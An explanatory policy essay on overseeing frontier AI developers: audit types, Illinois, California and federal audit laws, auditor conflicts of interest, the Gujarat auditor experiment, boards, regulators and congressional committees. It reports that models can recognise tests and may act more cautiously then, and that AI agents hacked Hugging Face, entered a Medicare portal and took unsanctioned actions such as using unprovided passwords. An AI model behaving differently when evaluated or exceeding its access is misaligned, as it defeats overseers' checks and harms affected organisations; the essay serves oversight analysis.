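Incident reports and employees' warnings depend on somebody inside the company deciding to speak up. An audit depends less on that, because outsiders ask for the evidence. But people use the word "audit" for three different kinds of work, and a developer can do well in one and badly in another.

### Testing, compliance and adequacy

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the discussion of SB 53, promises in its safety framework that it will test every model before release for its ability to help make pathogens, and that no employee will copy a model's weights without a colleague's approval.

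Testing the model shows what it can do. Outside biologists spend a few weeks trying to get dangerous help from Heron and write up how far they got. A compliance audit checks whether the company kept its promises. The auditor compares the date of the biology tests with the release date and reviews the log of approvals, which takes little knowledge of biology. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the promises are good enough. For example, requiring a colleague's approval might stop a careless employee, but it would not stop two employees who plan to steal the weights together.

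*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside scrutiny still relies on public information and publicly available products. When developers allow more access, they usually do so under private contracts and can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and what the evaluators publish. The paper proposes audits that combine all three jobs and examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is never released to customers.

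Legislators have mostly started with compliance, which is the easiest of the three to define. It is also the least useful when the framework is poor, and Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework a score of 18%.

### One audit under Illinois law

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The state Senate passed the bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill's text, from the Illinois General Assembly, shows how an audit of Heron's developer would work.

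The company must choose and hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

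The auditor then gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted originals of whatever the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The Illinois clause covers only materials, but the equivalent clause in the FRONTIER Act also covers personnel and systems. A federal auditor could therefore demand to interview the engineer who approved a transfer of model weights, while an auditor in Illinois might need the company's consent.

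Next comes the evidence. The law tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI, but they could borrow ordinary methods such as sampling. If the company breaks its approval rule in a fraction f of transfers, an auditor who checks n transfers at random finds at least one breach with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

An audit with a sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of catching a company that breaks the rule 5% of the time, but only about a 40% chance if the company breaks it 1% of the time. Both figures assume that the log is complete and accurate, and some of the agents' logs in the Hugging Face attack were not.

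The auditor's report, signed by the lead auditor, must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. It also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power to carry it out. The audit covers only the Act's section on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements, so it is narrower than Skadden's summary, which describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor apparently need not check whether the company reported its incidents on time, although outsiders would struggle to detect that breach without an audit.

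Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask for the report can also expect redactions.

No clause requires the company to follow the auditor's recommendations, but the Attorney General could sue over a deviation described in the report. To avoid a lawsuit, the company could fix the fault or amend the framework so that next year's audit checks for something easier to meet.

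### What an auditor can be sure of

An auditor's sign-off means little unless readers know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate this.

At level 1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. At levels 3 and 4, the auditor takes progressively less on trust, and at level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It says levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

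Auditors need more access at higher levels. The access listed in the paper includes the internal workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its premises, or let an AI system analyse documents that no outsider may read. The use of that system would itself need auditing, at least if the developer supplied it.

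Findings also go out of date within days or weeks as developers change their models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with automated monitoring and new reviews after a release or a serious incident. A yearly audit like Illinois's provides only the occasional review.

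The paper is the most careful account of the subject, but its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits. These staff know the work well and also stand to gain from more of it.

### California's voluntary scheme

California regulated auditors before it required audits. SB 813 and AB 1405 both became law on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until January 2028 to write the criteria, but Newsom's order brought the deadline forward to May 2027. Applicants must explain the tests and measures they propose to use, and the agency must set out procedures for suspending organisations with conflicts of interest, poor records or lax security. The organisations may accept payment from the companies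 they assess. No developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

A company might volunteer for an audit so that it can cite the audit in court. An earlier version of SB 813 could have protected developers in civil suits over models that a designated body had certified, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final law, having been audited to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. This weaker protection is sensible, but the clause refers to the performance of the audit, not its result. A developer could therefore cite an audit without disclosing the auditor's conclusions, and the injured person's lawyer would have to find them out.

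AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. From 2029, these auditors must register with the state. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids them to audit their own work and requires them to disclose gaps in the evidence. It also bars people from auditing any activity for which they had material responsibility as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months. The rule on auditors going to work for a company they audit is much weaker. It forbids them to seek or accept a job there only during the audit, so they could start work at the company within days of finishing. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months.

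The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. When Illinois was considering its law, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, likewise argued that no credible system of independent auditing existed yet, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports. This objection has merit but is partly circular, since few firms will train AI auditors before anyone has to hire them. Illinois's delay until 2028 is a reasonable answer. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that this leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

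Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The federal bill would require every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, presents this as an alternative to writing detailed technical standards into law.

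The June discussion draft required more frequent audits of mid-sized companies than the bill introduced in July. According to Your AI Reference (2026), the draft required audits every six months for any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bill keeps the six-month interval only for the verifiers' reports on very large developers. A company that had revenue of $600 million last year and $1.2 billion over three years, and spent $3 billion on AI in that time, would be audited once a year under the bill, for compliance only, instead of twice a year under the draft.

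| Text | What the outsider judges | Who takes part | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the framework and publication duties | Large frontier developers | Yearly from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Risks of an AI system, by methods the verifier proposes | Volunteers | No fixed interval |
| California AB 1405 | Compliance with state laws on AI | Auditors, who must register from 2029 | Depends on the other law |
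| FRONTIER Act, audit | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | Very large frontier developers | At least every six months |

The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the company could not soften the department's copy. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The U.S. House text doesn't itself penalise a company that rejects the recommendations, but it requires the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A verifier that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

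The bill sets an odd standard of adequacy, which a developer meets if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, accounting for the probability and size of each. If a verifier expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and sees a one-in-ten chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Few regulators would accept those odds for a nuclear plant, and the bill would leave the calculation to a private firm hired by the developer.

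### When the developer chooses and pays

Under all these texts, the company can choose its auditor. An auditor who cared only about money would soften a report if

q × V > p × L

Here V is the value of the client's future business, q is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing that business, p is the chance that somebody exposes a softened report, and L is what exposure would cost the auditor. Suppose a developer pays $2 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep it as a client for five years, so V is $10 million. If honesty raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, softening the report is worth $3 million to the auditor. With a 5% chance of exposure, the risk would deter the auditor only if exposure cost more than $60 million, which may be more than the auditing firm is worth.

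Accounting has faced the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Fraud brought Enron down a year later, and Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

The ban on fees that depend on the result barely changes q or V, since a disappointed developer can hire someone else next year. The FRONTIER Act mainly affects L. Under it, the Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. Fathom, an advocacy group, argues that competition between licensed verifiers will improve their methods. It might, but verifiers can also compete for developers'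 business by being more lenient.

The bill then reduces L by protecting verifiers from lawsuits. If a catastrophe followed a careless assessment, nobody could sue the licensed verifier for property damage. Seriously injured people and the families of those who died could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a firm with 30 employees could hardly take on the work, since a single claim might run to billions. But a cap on damages would have left verifiers with more reason to be careful.

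Most people who evaluate frontier models care about more than money, so the formula overstates the problem. But some of the pressure remains even when no money changes hands. METR says it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations. Yet CalMatters reports that in October 2026 METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", which they want to keep working with. Evaluators need access to a developer's models, so the developer can exert this pressure without making a threat, or even without meaning to.

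### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to relieve such pressure comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator for two years, they left about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under the old system. At the other plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured a random sample of the chimneys and waste pipes the auditors had measured. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

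Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

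Random assignment brought the formula's q close to zero, because a plant could no longer punish an honest auditor by hiring another. Repeat measurements raised p. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown.

### Assigning auditors to AI developers

Newsom's expert panel recommended in November that California license auditors and consider having officials assign evaluations to them, instead of letting AI companies hire them. Random Lengths News reports that the panel also wants independent testing and verification required at every stage of training, development and deployment. The Gujarat results are a good argument for having officials assign evaluations, and Saurous's testimony strengthens it. If officials chose OpenAI's evaluators next year, METR would have much less reason to worry about OpenAI's opinion of it.

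The comparison is closest for compliance audits. A second auditor can check the same records to establish whether the company tested Heron before release. The adequacy of its safeguards is a matter of judgement, so two honest experts may disagree about it, and a re-check would not show who was wrong. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also let developers forbid compliance auditors to copy documents or take notes, so a second auditor might have to start almost from scratch. The federal bill lets the Commerce Department order a special assessment of a very large developer to reproduce a verifier's findings, which is close to what happened in Gujarat, but the department could choose not to.

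Random assignment would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors who could measure smoke. There are only a few frontier developers and perhaps as few organisations able to assess them, and some of those organisations specialise in one danger. Random assignment might send cybersecurity experts to judge a company's work on pathogens. Officials could instead assign a group of auditors with the right mix of skills and rotate its members.

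The difficulty lies more in recruiting the right specialists than in the number needed. If six very large developers each needed two adequacy reports a year, and each report took 15 specialists four months, the work would require 60 full-time specialists. California alone could probably afford them, but many of the people qualified to judge a frontier model can earn far more by building one. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

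Honest readings in Gujarat also went to a regulator that could close a plant, which may explain why the worst polluters cut their emissions most. Better AI audits will change less if officials have no power to act on them. According to CalMatters, the panel would fund a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, which suggests that developers would still pay their auditors. Assigning auditors without paying them centrally would improve on the present system, but Duflo and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

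### Models that behave differently when tested

An AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. That model is old by December 2026 standards, and newer ones may well be better at telling tests from real use.

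A model that can tell a test from ordinary use can behave differently in each, though it may not. If it acts more cautiously when it recognises a test, the audit report will be reassuring even if the auditor and developer are both honest. Assigning auditors at random doesn't prevent this. Auditors can make their tests more realistic, or they can examine what models do in ordinary work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. The second approach requires auditors to be at the company most of the time.

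### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let in outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Later that month, the White House Accord added a voluntary promise of external auditors.

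An embedded evaluator could notice things that a yearly visitor would miss. A compliance auditor would have objected to the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack only if the company's own framework had required better monitoring. An evaluator working in the building might have asked to see the monitoring records and noticed what was missing.

Regulators in other industries have placed inspectors inside the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, and it moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept examiners inside large banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2009 review for the New York Fed, David Beim of Columbia University found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the firms they oversaw. Both groups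 worked for a public authority, so an evaluator who stays at Anthropic's or OpenAI's invitation has a weaker position than they did, and may feel Saurous's soft pressure every day.

It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data this autumn involved the kind of access Amodei described, though it may have been a separate arrangement. Under a voluntary pledge, the company decides the important details: whether evaluators can choose what to look at, publish without permission and stay on after an unwelcome finding.

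## Oversight bodies in companies, agencies and legislatures

Suppose an evaluator stationed at Heron's developer discovers that nobody monitored the company's agents for three weeks. Her discovery is of little use until it reaches somebody who can act on it, such as the company's board, a government agency or a committee of legislators. An overseer needs this information, the expertise to understand how serious the gap is, the independence to object, and the power to make the company close it. Boards, agencies and legislatures each lack at least one of these.

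### Boards of directors

A board has more power over a company than any regulator does. It can dismiss the chief executive, cancel a release or double the safety budget quickly and without court approval. Some boards delegate part of their oversight to a safety committee, a small group of directors who review the company's models, safeguards and accidents. OpenAI created one in May 2024. That September, chief executive Sam Altman left the committee, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became its chair, and it gained the authority to delay releases.

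Directors struggle to get information because they meet only a few times a year and mostly see what managers show them. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a September letter in which ten members of Congress noted that OpenAI did not know for roughly a week that its models had hacked Hugging Face. A board committee can't review an attack that the company's engineers have missed. It could ask beforehand how they would detect one, but few directors know enough about AI agents to pursue the question.

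Creating an oversight committee may change little, as the example of the aircraft maker Boeing shows. After two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Boeing created one in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, and federal investigators blamed Boeing's inadequate training and oversight of its factory staff. The committee may have prevented other faults, but it evidently did not learn enough about work on the factory floor.

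Directors who do object may not prevail. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

Pressure on boards can also come from the government. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a scandal that raised national security concerns. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him under pressure from President Trump and Vice President Vance. Nvidia is one of six companies that had recently promised the White House independent oversight by their boards, though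 this case did not concern model safety.

### The White House Accord

The promise is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) AP reports that Altman signed for OpenAI, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the company's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

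The Accord's commitments fit on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of its four steps, under which each company should:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
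2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well;
4. designate an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, and the design suits the problem. At Heron's developer, the internal team should spot the three missing weeks of monitoring. If it doesn't, the auditor might, and the board committee would hear about it from someone other than the manager responsible. The third step also goes further than SB 53.

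But a company that ignores the Accord breaks no new law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The four steps also keep every report inside the company, so the public and the government might not learn what the auditor found. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

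Older laws might make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, as it often has with privacy policies. California could also invoke SB 53's ban on false statements. In either case, someone would first have to discover that the company was not keeping its promise.

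Little happened in public for two months. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories and announced a timetable, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

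These dates are useful because outsiders can check whether the companies meet them. But the order is a little odd, because the companies will hire auditors up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The board committees may therefore have little to review at their first meetings. The standards are also internal, so each company writes its own.

### Agencies and their powers

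Government agencies are more independent than boards, but their powers and technical knowledge vary widely. The staff and budget figures below are the latest available for the European body and the two institutes, and some are well over a year old.

| Body | Staff and budget | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | More than 125 staff (2025) | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines |
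| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year (2025) | None of its own; tests models by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024, under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute | None of its own; works with developers by agreement |
| California Office of Emergency Services | A general emergency agency; SB 53 creates no separate AI unit | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks; the Attorney General brings any lawsuit |
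| New York's new office, in the Department of Financial Services | Large developers pay for it through a levy; duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Receives developers' statements and incident reports; can request more information |
| Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Does not exist unless the FRONTIER Act passes | Would receive incident reports; the Commerce Department would license verifiers and set minimum requirements |

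The bodies with the most experience of testing models mostly lack legal power, while California gave its reporting system to an agency that usually handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The EU AI Office comes closest to having both testing experience and legal power, but its staff of 125 is small for its job. Only some of them test models, and the office also has to write guidance and deal with companies across the EU.

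Under the AI Act, the Commission may start with an informal dialogue with a developer, then send a request that states its legal basis and purpose, lists the information wanted and sets a deadline. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers can be fined. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model and may ask for access to its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a model that seems to pose a systemic risk.

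The Commission sent its first binding information requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. An office that knows little about a model has to begin by asking, so a request is not an accusation. But the Commission can fine a company that ignores one, while a company that declines a request from the British or American institute loses some goodwill.

The FTC can also compel answers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expects the investigation to force executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. That could bring out evidence that no American disclosure law requires. But the FTC specializes in consumer protection and competition, and it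 will ask whether companies misled or harmed people, which is a narrower question than whether their models are safe.

Ferguson's second role, as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, complicates his independence. Trump announced the group on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and help keep America in the lead. Its tasks include considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which would be about 1 February 2027. Ferguson has said he will enforce existing law strictly, and has warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Both positions are reasonable, but he is now investigating the industry while helping to run a programme meant to make it succeed.

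### What technical staff can find

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a report on 122 agent runs. A run is an agent's complete attempt at a task, and its record can include the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its commands and their results. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, has cited tests by the institute in which frontier models took unsanctioned actions involving real people and organisations.

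Finding unauthorised behaviour by an AI agent takes people who can closely read the records of what it did. An agent might complete its task and report success, and only the list of commands would show that it had used a password nobody gave it. A specialist can then check whether the instructions were ambiguous, which would suggest a misunderstanding, or whether the agent had read a prohibition and worked around it. The specialist can also rerun the task with one feature changed to see whether the behaviour recurs. An official cannot make these checks from a short incident report alone.

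The sampling formula for audits also applies to tests by public institutes. In 122 independent runs, there is about a 91% chance of seeing misbehaviour that occurs in 2% of runs, but only about an 11% chance of seeing misbehaviour that occurs in one run in a thousand. At that lower rate, a company running a million sessions a day would have about a thousand cases daily. A small public institute can therefore discover that a kind of misbehaviour exists, but it needs the developer's own records to learn how often a rare one happens.

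The British institute has perhaps the best technical staff of any public body in the field, but a developer embarrassed by its reports could refuse it those records next time. A team like this would make better use of the Commission's powers, and having them would make its work more secure.

### A new agency or existing ones

Some American politicians want to combine the two in a new body. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan, favours an independent technical agency with enforcement authority like that of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have backed a permanent AI safety board within the Commerce Department, as IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports. The administration, by contrast, wants to promote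 innovation without new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

The main argument for a single body is expertise. Few people can analyse an AI agent's records or judge a safety framework, and if ten agencies each hire two of them, none will have a working team. A single agency would also be unable to blame another if it missed a warning.

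Existing agencies can start sooner, because they already have investigators, lawyers and courts that recognise their powers. They also know their own fields. A bank supervisor understands better than a machine learning researcher how a faulty AI system could set off a bank run. However, separate agencies leave out anything outside all of their remits, such as a developer's internal use of an unreleased model.

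A regulator that oversees only one industry is also easier to capture, meaning it comes to serve the companies it regulates. Its staff meet the same few firms every week, and its budget may depend on politicians those firms support. The danger is greater if the agency also has to promote the industry. Largely for this reason, Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and created a separate agency to regulate nuclear power.

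Both the FRONTIER Act and the three senators would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department. One argument against this is that the department exists to help American business. It also decides which advanced chips Nvidia may sell to China. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times investigation into the department's handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips. Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's legal team contacted them, and the case then passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Even if it had, an AI regulator there would report to a secretary who also wants the industry to sell more.

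New York's compromise looks better than either extreme. The state put a new office inside a department that already supervises banks and insurers, so the office can hire AI specialists without building a legal staff from scratch. The levy on large developers also protects it from budget cuts. But the office has yet to supervise anyone, and the model would be harder to copy in Washington, where a president can replace a department head at will.

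### What a legislative committee can do

A legislative committee has four main tools. It can question witnesses at a hearing, order people by subpoena to testify or produce documents, publish its findings, and draft a bill. An investigation often begins with a letter asking for documents. If the company refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, and the threat of one is frequently enough to make the company comply.

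In the US House of Representatives, much of a committee's power belongs to its chair. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) says that a chair controls the agenda, decides which bills get a vote and can usually issue subpoenas. The chair of the House Oversight Committee must consult the most senior member of the minority party before issuing one, but National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) says this "imposes little meaningful limitation". The House will adopt new rules when it convenes on 3 January 2027, which could in principle change this arrangement.

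If a witness ignores a congressional subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold her in contempt. But only the Justice Department can prosecute her, and it answers to the president. The Senate can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a private company, but this takes months.

Turning findings into law is harder still. After November's elections, the Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. If every member votes, overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes.

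Legislators outside the United States also have trouble getting testimony from many of the engineers who understand frontier models. Australian legislators held a hearing in Sydney in October 2026, weeks after their government learned that AI agents had got into a Medicare portal. Such a hearing puts answers on the public record, and an Australian committee can summon people who are in Australia. But its summons has no force in San Francisco, where many of these engineers work. The committee has to rely on a company's local staff, who may know little about a model's training, or on executives who choose to appear because the company wants to do business in the country.

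Hearings produce useful information. Californians learned at an August hearing why the state had not treated the Hugging Face attack as reportable, and at an October hearing they learned about the soft pressure on auditors. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began investigating the attack and wider allegations about the dangers of AI.

An oversight body can waste its opportunity if its members lack expertise. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April roundtable held by a House Oversight subcommittee. Members asked about government staff using chatbots, pornographic images, military models that refuse orders, energy use and whether humanity might be engineering its own destruction. These are fair questions, but one session can't get far with any of them. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith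 that Congress would adopt sensible guardrails.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than developers to write the rules for AI, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Developers do know more about their models, but legislators regulate aircraft and medicines without being able to design either, by hiring experts and giving them authority. Understanding how a model works also doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept for the sake of a company's product.

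In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives and others briefed senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that the press and the public could not assess the executives' claims, and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. They think secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills. That is hard to prove, since Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations and many bills fail after public hearings. Their advice to avoid closed-door hearings is still sound, because a committee can close a hearing briefly to discuss a security flaw and hold the rest in public.

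### The dispute over a congressional AI committee

Congress divides responsibility for AI among committees on commerce, intelligence, science, the courts, banking and the armed forces. Luján wrote to the Senate's leaders on 24 September to ask for a select committee, a body that one chamber sets up for a particular subject. He said that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that the new committee would complement the existing ones. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had made a similar request two weeks earlier.

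The proposal became an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates asking for their plans, and he too proposed a select committee. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. He also promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation within 100 days, including mandatory independent evaluations. Schumer, who won on 1 December, has not stated a position.

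Existing committee chairs have the most to lose from a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is about to take over the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Semafor then reported, as Lau and colleagues note, that some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Zoe Lofgren of California, who is likely to chair the House science committee, names AI among her legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*.

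The chairs are protecting their own jurisdiction, but their objection has merit. Several of them are already working on AI bills, and a new committee would need months to hire staff. Its value would also depend on its powers, which its supporters have not specified. Luján's letter did not set out a detailed jurisdiction. The House's select committee on climate change, which existed from 2019 to 2023, could hold hearings and publish recommendations, but could not issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. Existing committees took up some of its ideas. A similar committee on AI would help Congress build expertise but would not give it more power over developers.

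The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, had far greater powers. It drafted legislation and controlled almost all nuclear policy in Congress. Its members became experts, but critics came to see them as advocates for nuclear power, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. An AI committee with exclusive control could also come to be seen as an advocate for the technology it oversees. A select committee with its own technical staff and subpoena power would probably be better, with existing committees keeping the right to write bills.

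### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Representatives George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators that can endorse bills and invite speakers but can't subpoena anyone or send a bill to the floor.

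Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) describes the caucus's plans to propose and endorse legislation, connect congressional offices with outside experts, and give members who sit on none of the relevant committees a way to contribute. After a serious incident, the caucus will bring together developers, experts and officials to brief members. These briefings could be useful within days of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, when a formal inquiry would still be in its early stages. However, developers would attend voluntarily and decide what to reveal.

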